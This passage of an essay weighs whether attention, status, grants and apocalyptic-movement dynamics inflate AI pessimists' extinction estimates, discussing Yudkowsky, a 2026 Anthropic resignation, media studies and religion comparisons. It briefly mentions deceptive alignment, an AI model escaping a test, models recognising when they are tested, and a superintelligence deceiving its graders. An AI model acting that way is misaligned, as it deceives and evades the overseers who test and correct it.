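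Elmore replied that a wider circle of people would naturally include lower estimates, but that many of them still treated extinction as the only thing that could justify intervening. The two then disagreed about an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which Elmore remembered as sympathetic to the view that technology is good and AI is the only exception. The commenter pointed to its ending, which calls the pro-technology argument nonsense when people use it that way. Elmore said she was going from memory and would take the commenter's word. She gave none of the other examples the commenter had asked for, so her explanation remains a hunch. It could explain only the extreme estimates, and most of the prominent pessimists whose estimates are public put the risk well below 90%.

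Her point about the threshold is sound even if she is wrong about libertarians, but it removes only one motive for inflating the estimate. A 5% risk might justify compulsory testing or a short pause but not a permanent worldwide ban, so someone who wants the ban still has a reason to prefer a higher estimate. An advocate who needs only 5% may also face voters who need 50%, and be tempted to exaggerate to persuade them. And Petra's importance as a rescuer keeps growing as the risk rises well past 5%. Elmore's own estimate was already far above her threshold when fear pushed it higher, although she gained nothing from the increase.

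### What can "it's not about me" show?

Yudkowsky, who invented the idea of heroic responsibility, has also refused more firmly than any other pessimist to be a tragic hero. In the December 2025 essay, he complains that journalists come to him hoping for a story about a tortured soul. He considers it a cliché for a character to go mad as the world ends, and says he decided not to write himself that way.

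Yudkowsky dislikes the same thing in other people. Long before modern AI, he met someone who believed they were about to build a machine as intelligent as a human. After talking to him, this person began agonising about having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky was annoyed less by the overconfidence than by the person having found "a new way of being the story's subject". He thinks President Truman was right to be angry when J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, came to him full of remorse. Yudkowsky spent his own teenage years trying to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He says he reviewed the mistake, changed his policies and went back to work without making a show of regret.

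Despite the apparent conflict, this is consistent with his line "it's always your fault" if responsibility means what a person is willing to do, as in the Reddit reply. A rescuer can feel obliged to fix the whole problem and still think their guilt about it is of no interest to anyone.

Yudkowsky's disavowal is limited evidence about his motives because it rejects only a way of behaving. Somebody who never makes a scene may still enjoy being the one who saw the danger first. The essay also isn't especially modest. His imagined answer to the journalists begins "I am a better writer than you". One commenter noted that rolling his eyes at people who make themselves the subject still looks like a judgement about status.

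Yudkowsky also says he keeps questions of fact "absolutely separated from the consequences of believing things", which bears more directly on his estimate. None of the rewards discussed so far would bias someone who did this. But people engaged in motivated reasoning believe they are being objective, so a biased person could sincerely make the same claim.

A conclusion that took away Yudkowsky's role as rescuer would be better evidence, and he may have reached one. DT Next reports that in 2022 he announced that he and his institute were adopting a strategy he called "death with dignity", which some readers took for an April Fools' joke. He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want, and would hardly even try. Someone who wanted above all to be the man who saves the world would probably not announce that it can't be saved.

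A determined critic can answer that Yudkowsky had simply changed roles, from the hero who saves the world to the last sane man. One LessWrong user thought that people working on alignment were heroes precisely because nearly everyone else was ignoring the danger, and compared them to Winston in George Orwell's *1984*, whom Orwell saw as the last sane man in Europe. The last sane man doesn't have to save anybody, so a p(doom) of 99% can flatter him as much as one of 50%. But a critic who can assign Yudkowsky either role can explain any high estimate, so we learn very little about him from the explanation.

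Another user disagreed that these people were heroes, arguing that being right when most people are wrong isn't enough and that a hero has to sacrifice something or seriously risk doing so. In this user's view, someone who goes into alignment research at the start of a career gives up very little. The field is booming, and anyone who does relevant work will be at the forefront of an important technology for years. Those in the rationalist or effective altruist communities will also have high status among the people whose opinion matters to them. The user said that the work may be just as important but isn't heroic, and that people would be less stressed if they stopped treating their lives as an epic drama.

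If that is right, most alignment researchers have no great sacrifice to justify, and Petra, who gave up a good salary, is less typical than she looks. They may still see themselves as heroic, and a role that requires so little sacrifice may even attract more people who like the idea of it. The first user replied by citing the French Resistance, whose members risked their own lives and their families' and then spent decades insisting that they weren't heroes, because they had only done what anyone should.

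## Do attention, status and grants reward alarm?

Anyone can feel like a rescuer in private, but attention, status and grants come from other people, whose choices can favour alarm even when every speaker is sincere.

Suppose 1,000 researchers each publish an honest estimate of the risk from AI. Of these, 900 estimate 5% and 100 estimate 50%, so the average is 9.5%. If each high estimate reaches 20 times as many readers as each low one, the average estimate readers see is 36%. Someone who follows the news will think researchers are almost four times as worried as they are, even though nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind.

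Audiences also choose which of a person's remarks to share. Petra might spend an hour on a podcast explaining why she is unsure about her 40% estimate, then mention that she has stopped paying into her pension. If only the pension remark circulates, people will think she is far more certain than she is.

Both examples assume that alarming statements spread further than calm ones. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption, though not with warnings about AI.

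### Do people reward a warning?

Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, asked whether people who pass on warnings seem more competent. In their first study, 111 Americans read pairs of product descriptions, supposedly by two different writers. The descriptions in each pair were nearly identical, but only one contained a warning. For a trek through the Amazon, one writer mentioned leeches that cause serious burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Participants chose the more competent writer or said they didn't know.

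A second study, with 129 people, tested whether any negative remark would make a writer look knowledgeable. The rival description contained something negative but harmless, such as the fact that a stew looks grey. Most people still chose the writer who gave the warning.

| Product | Chose the warning over a neutral remark | Chose the warning over a negative remark |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon trek | 73.0% | 71.3% |
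| Computer program | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| Wildebeest stew | 55.9% | 60.5% |

In another study, 69 people rated how useful one description was before they saw the other. On a seven-point scale, the first description they read averaged 5.4 if it contained a warning and 5.5 if it didn't. A description with a warning scored higher only when people had already read one without a warning. Participants in the last study also found the writers who gave warnings less pleasant.

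The participants may have been right, since someone who knows that pressing a certain key can damage your hard disk does know something useful. Boyer and Parren suspect that graver threats would have at least as strong an effect, but they didn't test any. None of the writers in their experiments had heard about the leeches and thought them harmless. A sceptic about AI risk is like that missing writer, because they know about the alleged danger and dispute it, and they might look more competent for having an answer.

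The evidence on attention comes from much larger experiments. Between 2013 and 2015 the website Upworthy, a pioneer of clickbait, randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained the records of 22,743 Upworthy experiments and kept the 12,448 that compared headlines. These included 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy had shown over 205 million times.

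Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. This relative increase is small. A typical headline shown 10,000 times got about 139 clicks, so one more negative word would bring that to about 142. Each positive word lowered the rate by about 1%.

Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The result for fear counts against the idea that frightening people reliably gets their attention. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may matter more for sharing, because people click in private but share in front of others. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* supports part of this, but negative articles aren't necessarily frightening.

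The Upworthy data also compare wordings of one story, so they can't show which stories or speakers an editor will choose. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), which is mainly about social psychology's gloomy picture of human nature, describes research finding that newsrooms favour events that are very negative, very large and unexpected. Human extinction is about as negative and large as an event can be, and a warning about it is more surprising from someone who builds AI than from a campaigner.

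### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training AI models. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

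As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

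The post passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million.

How stark a warning was can't fully explain how far it spread. Audiences may have preferred the starkest warning to Leike's, since his complaint that safety came second to "shiny products" was much milder than saying everyone might die. But Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", and his post spread least of the three.

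Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. Americans had become hostile to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Polls first showed a majority against them in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's post, and by September at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about AI, makes a similar point in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He says people had been raising alarms for years, but the public had been less receptive. He attributes the change partly to AI's growing abilities and a security incident involving OpenAI.

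Some of those causes are more relevant to extinction than others. An AI model escaping from a test is relevant evidence, but a higher electricity bill is not. People were partly responding to evidence if they became more willing to listen because of what AI models had done, but not if they were angry about data centres.

People can also come to find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. They then repeat it, so others hear it more often. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. As Lichtenberg points out, this can happen to a true warning as easily as to a false one, so Coxon's view count is not evidence of whether he was right.

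Attention then moved to Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon, in which he gave his personal estimate of the risk as more than 10% within a decade. When the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, he called a figure of that size not unreasonable. The AI researcher Gary Marcus worries about cyberattacks and disinformation but knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and regrets that the views that reached the public included some of the most extreme.

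His complaint only partly fits the model of the 1,000 researchers. Hinton's research made him famous long before he warned about extinction. Demand for alarming views therefore doesn't explain his fame, but it could explain why a broadcaster now calls him instead of an equally distinguished colleague who isn't alarmed.

### Status inside the companies

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that more senior employees at AI companies are generally more worried. If he is right, the best-known insiders would be more alarmed than typical employees even if the public took no interest.

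Senior people may be more alarmed because they know more. It may also be that the people who took powerful AI seriously earliest joined first and have had the most time to rise. A company that thinks of itself as careful might also promote people who worry. An outsider should give extra weight to senior people's alarm only if it comes from better information, and Marks's remark doesn't show whether it does.

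Lambert suspects that status distorts judgement here. Many of the researchers who expect AI to improve itself at great speed were the first to bet on the present methods, and they have repeatedly been right. He thinks this has made them too confident about what comes next. He also says that people at the leading companies, Anthropic above all, work with "a religious energy" and lose touch with how things look from outside. He and his friends share this impression, but their distance from the companies could mislead them too. The researchers' record is also a reason to trust their forecasts of AI's abilities, though a weaker reason to trust their views on whether AI will kill people.

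### A stunt, a campaign or a cult?

Critics disagreed about Coxon's motives. Some suspected a publicity stunt for the industry, a suspicion that Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, attributes to people's distrust of the industry. Another suspicion, discussed in an interview carried by the public broadcaster TPT, is that companies like Anthropic talk about doom so that they can shape the rules for their own industry. The White House adviser David Sacks calls this "regulatory capture".

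A third accusation was that campaigners had organised the whole thing. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, written for the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) alleges that a public relations firm was involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. According to Lambert, Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert guesses that he also asked safety groups to promote the post, which is normal practice. Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere and that nobody involved knew how far it would go.

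If Smith is right, Coxon was not fully candid about his publicity. But someone who believed that millions of lives were in danger would want as much publicity as possible, so having a PR firm is little evidence either way about whether he believed it.

*The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial on the newspaper-style site Issues & Insights, grouped Coxon with failed prophets such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in 1970. It attributed to Coxon the sentence "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade," as if the forecast were his own, but he had written that the people building AI believe it *could*.

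### What giving up money proves

Accused of promoting his employer, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before he received any of his Anthropic shares. Employees had to stay for six months to receive them, and he had left after four.

Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative because someone insincere would be less willing to pay the price. Shares in an AI company normally give their owner a reason to play down the danger. Someone who wanted only attention could have waited two months, kept the shares and posted the same words. An article in Fortune (2026) noted that Coxon had backed his words with his own money.

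When he had to decide, the most recent comparable post had reached about a million people. Few would give up a stake in Anthropic for that much attention, though the attention he eventually got may have been worth more to him than the shares.

The signal is imperfect because Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. A long pause in AI development would probably reduce their value, but rules that kept out new competitors, which Sacks suspects the companies want, could increase it. So the shares don't give him a clear financial incentive either to raise alarm or to play down the risk.

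Even a perfect signal would not reveal Coxon's p(doom), because his post gave no probability and a researcher with a low estimate might still resign over it. Researchers who agree about the danger can also disagree about whether leaving helps. Hubinger, whose estimate was more than 10%, stayed. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

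A sincere estimate can still be wrong. A costly resignation is evidence against one of the three versions of Petra, the one who privately believes 15% and says 40% on air. It does nothing to rule out the version who talked herself into 40%, because she believes it just as firmly. Resigning may even strengthen her bias, because she would have given up her shares for nothing if the danger turned out to be small.

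To judge whether a belief is accurate, one needs to know what led the person to it. Coxon's post said little about that, a complaint made in the same Fortune article. He was more useful to Axios, where he said it was now a daily fact of the work that AI models know when someone is testing them. Other researchers can check a statement like that without judging his character.

Daniel Kokotajlo is a stronger case. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company told him he would lose stock options worth millions of dollars unless he signed an agreement not to criticise it. He refused. After the story became a scandal, OpenAI said it would stop imposing the condition on employees. Scott Alexander, who later worked with him, described this in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion* and called the refusal an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence".

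Kokotajlo's honesty is hard to dispute, but it doesn't make him competent. Alexander had much better evidence of competence, a forecast of the next five years of AI that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Alexander thought it had come out almost exactly right, while Kokotajlo said it got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong but had held up pretty well overall. That record deserves weight when he predicts what AI will be able to do, but less when he predicts whether AI will turn on people, because the 2021 forecast stopped before that point.

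Alexander also said the refusal was one reason he couldn't turn down an invitation to join Kokotajlo's next project, *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. He described several team members as his heroes. So Kokotajlo's willingness to lose money earned him standing, at least with Alexander. There is no sign that he refused in order to gain it. But proof that people gave up money won't satisfy a critic who thinks they want status more.

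### How grants could select for high estimates

A charity that works on AI risk usually sells nothing and depends on grants. If its staff conclude that the risk is negligible, they have no reason to apply for another grant. Grants may be a modest temptation for someone who took a pay cut to join. They matter more because they determine which organisations will still exist in five years.

Much of the money has come from a few donors. The largest has long been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is another major donor. There is no official total for the field, but in early 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through one call for proposals. Spending changes quickly, so that figure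 is a poor guide to current levels.

Suppose a funder that puts the risk at 20% receives ten applications. The applicants' own estimates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%, which average about 14%. The funder never asks for these numbers, but proposals from people who share its sense of urgency seem more important to it, and it supports the five applicants at 10% or above. Their average is 25%. The other five leave the field, and a survey a year later finds a much higher average estimate, although nobody has raised their own. If the funder then asks its grantees to review the next round of applications, the average may rise again.

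A funder would support people who share its concern whether it was right or wrong about the risk, just as a cancer charity supports people who think cancer is a serious problem. But when a handful of donors pay for most of the work, agreement among the people they support adds little evidence beyond the donors' own belief. That belief needs a separate explanation, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were already rich when they began funding this work and receive no grants for it.

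A funder can also counteract its own influence by rewarding challenges to its views. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. One winner, David Wheaton, argued that by default there was less than a 1% chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' goals until it can safely stop pretending. The prize suggests that Open Philanthropy didn't want to hear only alarm, though one contest can't show how it chose its grantees.

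### What alarm costs

For years, people risked respectable careers by claiming that AI could kill everyone. Lichtenberg says the claim circulated among AI researchers and effective altruists, but politicians largely couldn't discuss it safely. Mass attention therefore can't explain why people believed it then, though the admiration of a small circle might have been enough reward for some.

People who warn about AI risk still face ridicule. After Coxon's post, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". Ball called Coxon a junior researcher and found it odd that he had caused such a frenzy with claims others had been making for years. According to Lambert, people attacked Coxon personally, using details of his account and his life.

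Forecasters who give dates also risk embarrassment. Alexander told Patel that the usual fate of a scenario like *AI 2027* is to be "totally humiliated when everything goes completely differently". That prospect can make forecasters more cautious. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast originally continued into 2027, but he says he "chickened out" and deleted that chapter because he found the year so confusing and uncertain.

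A failed prediction can also damage the credibility of people other than the speaker. Issues & Insights dismissed Coxon because of what Ehrlich had said about food more than half a century earlier. Similarly, someone who predicts that the world will end in 2030 gets attention now, and if it doesn't end, more careful pessimists will share the embarrassment. Hubinger could be discredited even if his estimate is sound. A risk of just over 10% within a decade leaves almost a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade, and if it does, many people will remember him as wrong.

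Raising alarm can also lose a company business or political support, but September 2026 provides surprisingly little evidence of this. Michael said that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, but this followed a separate dispute over limits on military use of the company's models. Sacks did demand that Anthropic postpone going public until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. That delay would have been expensive for Anthropic, which is some reason to doubt that the claims were a marketing stunt.

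Alarm about AI has also come with political support and a prominent appointment. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, promised a bill to pause AI development. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, warned that humanity could lose control of AI very soon and that most people could die. The Next Web reports that OpenAI announced he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation.

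## How closely does alarm about AI resemble an apocalyptic movement?

An apocalyptic, or millenarian, movement is a group organised around the belief that the present world will soon end or be transformed. Its members can get all the non-financial rewards discussed so far: a purpose, a part in the rescue, an audience and one another's respect. Critics who call AI pessimists a doomsday cult imply that these rewards, much more than evidence, sustain the pessimists' belief.

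Scholars of religion first compared AI with apocalyptic belief long before the comparison became an insult, and they were writing about people who had high hopes for AI. According to Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same three elements in popular science books about robotics and AI. As Geraci and Robinson explain, he was writing about Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who hoped that people would escape their bodies and live on in machines.

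Alarm about AI closely resembles an apocalyptic movement, but we can learn little from the resemblance about high estimates of p(doom). The believers Geraci describes wanted to escape the present world, while people who fear that AI will destroy it presumably value it.

### Cegłowski's visitors in robes

In a talk in Zagreb, published as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his website Idle Words, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski used the comparison to criticize people who fear AI. His main target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book, also called *Superintelligence*, argued that a machine could quickly become far more intelligent than people and destroy them.

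Cegłowski breaks the argument into six premises. The first three are that thinking minds exist, that they consist of ordinary matter, so people could in principle build one, and that minds much more capable than ours are possible. The other three are that computers can still become far smaller and faster, that a machine mind would work at electronic speed, and that it would want to improve itself, whatever else it wanted. Under this last premise, each improvement would make it better at improving itself, until it reached some natural limit.

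Cegłowski first attacked these premises directly, mostly with jokes. He argued that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked his cat into a carrier. An intelligent machine might not want to improve itself or conquer anything, he argued, since the cleverest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. He also said that AI worked by training fairly simple networks on a lot of data, so a machine could improve itself only by retraining on more data. That point looks weaker now that AI systems can do long programming jobs.

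Cegłowski's other argument is for listeners who find the six premises convincing anyway. Suppose people in robes and beads come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You question them for an hour and can't find a mistake. If you judge their case on its merits, you are taking what he calls the inside view. From the outside, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude from everything you know about such groups that this is a cult. He advises giving weight to the outside view even when you can't refute the argument.

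He thinks the feeling of being persuaded is unreliable. When he lived in Vermont, he used to drive home at night listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites Scott Alexander, who as a young man found one crank history after another convincing until he noticed that they contradicted each other.

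Cegłowski argues that AI alarm, seen from outside, looks like a religion for atheists. He says its believers expect to build a god instead of worshipping an existing one. They have several routes to immortality, a few lone heroes and a great sense of urgency, "and of course, they need money!" He adds that they gain credibility with each other by having outlandish ideas, and that they multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives until nothing else seems worth doing.

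Cegłowski's advice is sensible for someone who can't check the argument, but it would have failed at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. A visitor in 1944 would have found brilliant young people living behind a fence on a remote mesa, forbidden to tell their families what they were doing and convinced, correctly, that it would change history. Cegłowski opens his talk with these physicists, who had to work out whether a test explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They settled the question by calculation, which is the inside view. He says they could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions, whereas nobody understands minds that well. But this is a reason to be unsure about AI, which is compatible with a p(doom) of 10%.

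The outside view also depends on whom one looks at. Several of Cegłowski's examples, including Kurzweil and Altman, are people who want advanced AI. His complaint about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to someone with a p(doom) of 20%, who can think the risk matters without counting trillions of future people. The people who worry now include Hinton, Bengio and Gowers, whose careers look entirely conventional, and that should count slightly in favour of the alarm if the oddness of other believers counts against it.

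### Hope at a conference and despair on a forum

An anthropologist who studied anxiety about AI compared two groups in an article based on a 2018 lecture. One group was the roughly 60 people at a conference in Britain. Most were young men, and many were interested in transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. A speaker told them they had a duty to phase out suffering. When the anthropologist suggested that their search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

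Her other group was LessWrong, which she chose as an example of despair. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84.2% of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views. Her main evidence is a thought experiment from 2010 called Roko's Basilisk, after the member who posted it. Roko imagined a future superintelligence so devoted to human welfare that it would punish anyone who had known it was possible but hadn't helped create it, because the threat would encourage people to build it sooner. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, while other members said they had heard the same story in Sunday school.

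Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calls the basilisk "AI hell", which seems fair. He also considers it more influential than Way of the Future, a church that a former Google engineer founded to worship AI, though he doesn't say how many believers the basilisk has. But the basilisk would punish people for failing to build superintelligence, and Yudkowsky wants nobody to build it. However frightening the idea was in 2010, it can't explain why he thinks AI will kill everyone.

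The anthropologist also says it can be reassuring to feel that one knows where the future is heading, even if it is heading somewhere terrible. This bears more directly on bias. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* gives a first-person account of a similar pull to raise one's p(doom) just to settle the matter.

### Who is the newer criticism about?

Many recent critics who call AI a religion are talking about the people who want to build it, as in the following three examples, none of which involves a high p(doom). Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, came to hear Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 as a preacher's promise that the lion would lie down with the lamb, rather than as economics. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, objects to staking the economy on the belief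 that a machine will soon solve all of humanity's problems. The Immanent Frame's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026) says that a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, which repeats "we believe", sounds like a creed.

Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares pessimists' warnings about AI to an apocalyptic story in six stages. First, the world is in a bad state, which in the AI version is the condition of having human bodies and minds. Second, someone prophesies a great change, in this case that technology will free people from them. Third comes a time of trials, which is mass unemployment. Fourth, humanity comes close to destruction, here by a misaligned superintelligence. Fifth, a higher power intervenes, a role filled by researchers who solve alignment. Sixth, the survivors enter a perfect world, which is digital immortality. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter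 less for policy than as an expression of old, repressed anxieties.

Thelot has to combine the views of two groups to complete the pattern. The contempt for human bodies and the digital paradise come from enthusiasts such as Kurzweil, while the near-destruction comes from pessimists. She says that in both the Christian and the AI stories the cataclysm is necessary for paradise to arrive. But Yudkowsky doesn't think a catastrophe would lead to anything. His story stops at the fourth stage, without the paradise, which makes it a rather poor match for a religious apocalypse.

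In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) criticises both groups and the academic study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He says many stories about superintelligence would mean the same if the word were replaced with "magic" or "deity". The substitution works for some of Bostrom's wilder passages, but it works badly for a claim such as "a superintelligence trained to please its graders might learn to deceive them", because that claim depends on a training process that deities don't go through. Grba's test helps separate vague claims from specific ones, but a critic has to apply it sentence by sentence.

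### Six features of an apocalyptic movement

Apocalyptic movements expect the end soon, and so do some pessimists. Williams's conditional 70%, for example, has a deadline of three years. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), Gilman responded to Coxon's "by the end of the decade" with the suggestion that it was time to buy better wine. But some high estimates of p(doom), such as Irving's 50%, have no date. According to Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Yudkowsky deliberately avoids giving specific dates. Political campaigns also set urgent deadlines, often for good reasons.

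The idea of a chosen few who see what is coming described LessWrong well in 2010, when few other people were worried about AI. It describes pessimists less well now that a warning can get 100 million views. Scientists who propose a new theory also tend to be a minority who think everyone else is missing something, and some of them are right. In many religions, the chosen few also expect to be saved, whereas AI pessimists mostly expect to die with the rest of humanity.

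Some pessimists about AI also think paradise is possible. According to Palladium, Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would exterminate humanity by default, but would create a permanent utopia if researchers got its goals exactly right on the first try. A post on an effective altruism forum compared such arguments to a stranger's announcement that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200, and that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare and will otherwise die or live in hell. One commenter replied that people in the religious story know what the god wants, whereas the AI story is more like a sorcerer summoning a demon.

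In the Book of Revelation, catastrophe comes before paradise, so believers can welcome it as a sign, whereas AI pessimists see catastrophe and paradise as alternatives. Someone who wants a pause so her children can grow up in roughly today's world may not be hoping for paradise. The promise of a perfect future is common in politics too. Cegłowski recalls that communist officials used it to explain why everything was broken in the meantime.

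Yudkowsky has some of the marks of a religious leader. Epstein calls him "a kind of prophetic hero", and his essays and his Harry Potter novel brought many people into the rationalist community. The effective altruists' habits look religious too, as the same forum post noted. Many pledge part of their income, follow special diets and study key texts in small groups. The comparison with religion fits these two communities much better than it fits academics like Hinton and Gowers. Political parties and schools of economics also have founders and canonical books, so these features don't by themselves make a movement religious.

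However, some of the people Yudkowsky influenced most have not followed him as they would a prophet, and are building the superintelligence he wants nobody to build. According to Arc, Shane Legg first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who put $2.25 million into their new AI company, DeepMind. Landau-Taylor thinks Yudkowsky's predictions also inspired Altman, Musk and Amodei to start their AI companies.

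The evidence on how the community treats doubters is mixed, and many political parties treat dissenters worse. One LessWrong commenter feared that their criticism of the community might destroy the world, which suggests that dissent can feel very dangerous. Cegłowski had seen rationalists refer to people they considered ineffective as "Non Player Characters", the background characters in a video game. But when Valentine told the forum's readers that many of them were using fear like a drug, they argued with him at length. Open Philanthropy gave Wheaton a prize for arguing that one of the main routes to disaster was very unlikely. Even the ban on Roko's Basilisk silenced someone for posting an idea considered too frightening, not for doubting the danger.

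Revising a prediction after its date has passed is the hardest feature to judge, because the best-known dates are still in the future. Many people took the title of *AI 2027* to mean that the apocalypse would come that year. Its creators added a clarification at the top, quoted by Landau-Taylor, that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. They had said this in the original's first footnote, so the clarification wasn't an excuse for a failed prophecy. But Landau-Taylor points out that forecasters who speak only of plausible scenarios can never be publicly proved wrong, and this applies even more to someone who gives no dates.

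### Do believers become more fervent when a prophecy fails?

The idea that they do comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the social psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said beings from space were sending her messages. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers a flying saucer would rescue them first.

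Neither the saucer nor the flood came. Before dawn Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the book, believers who had avoided publicity then called the newspapers and began looking for converts.

Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. Some members had given up jobs or possessions and couldn't bear to have done so for nothing. Persuading other people would make the belief feel true again. He expected people to respond this way only if, among other conditions, they had made sacrifices that were hard to undo, events had clearly refuted a specific prediction, and they had other believers to support them.

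In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a re-examination of the study based on recently opened archive material. He found that the group had been seeking converts *before* the date, and that it soon broke up afterwards and most members abandoned the belief. The researchers had also interfered. One observer invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and helped cause some of the events the book reports. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it.

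Martin later led another spiritual group under the name Sister Thedra, so she kept much of her faith. But a leader carrying on after most of her followers have left is very different from a whole group becoming more fervent. Pessimists may still make excuses for failed forecasts if nothing terrible has happened by 2032, but Festinger's case isn't a good reason to expect their conviction to grow.

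Landau-Taylor says in Palladium that people give an apocalypse about 20 or 30 years to arrive, then lose interest without admitting that the prediction failed, leaving only a few holdouts. For popular fear of AI, he counts those years from about 2022. But Yudkowsky's institute dates from 2000, and its concerns have spread most in its third decade. The obvious explanation is that AI improved enormously in that time, whereas Dorothy Martin had no comparable evidence for her flying saucers. The next section considers whether earlier failures make the present warning improbable.

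### What pessimists do differently

Pessimists about AI differ from prophets in that experiments can test some of their claims. Publishing an argument isn't enough to distinguish them, because William Miller, the American preacher whose followers expected Christ to return in the 1840s, published his calculations from the Bible. No experiment could have shown that he was wrong, but someone who thinks AI will deceive its makers can test whether present models do so, and under what conditions. In 2016 Cegłowski could call AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Experiments can now test parts of it, though none can show whether a machine much more intelligent than people would kill them.

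Pessimists also disagree in public about how likely the catastrophe is. Bengio's 20% and Yampolskiy's 99.9% are both pessimistic by the definition used here, yet Bengio thinks humanity will probably survive. It would be unusual for a church's leading members to put the chance of the Second Coming at 20%.

Many pessimists hope they are wrong. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* comes from a writer who has a young child and would obviously love the forecast to fail. If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to admit that the pessimists had been right. They therefore can't look forward to vindication, one of the usual attractions of prophecy, although they can still enjoy a sense of purpose and standing while they wait.

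### Apocalypse and extinction

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan argues that the comparison confuses two nearly opposite ideas. In his account, an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, because the good are rewarded and history turns out to have had a point. Extinction removes the only beings known to care about right and wrong, and the universe carries on without them. He has written a book arguing that the idea of extinction is distinctly modern. Moynihan has a stake in the debate, as a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, but he concedes a good deal to the critics.

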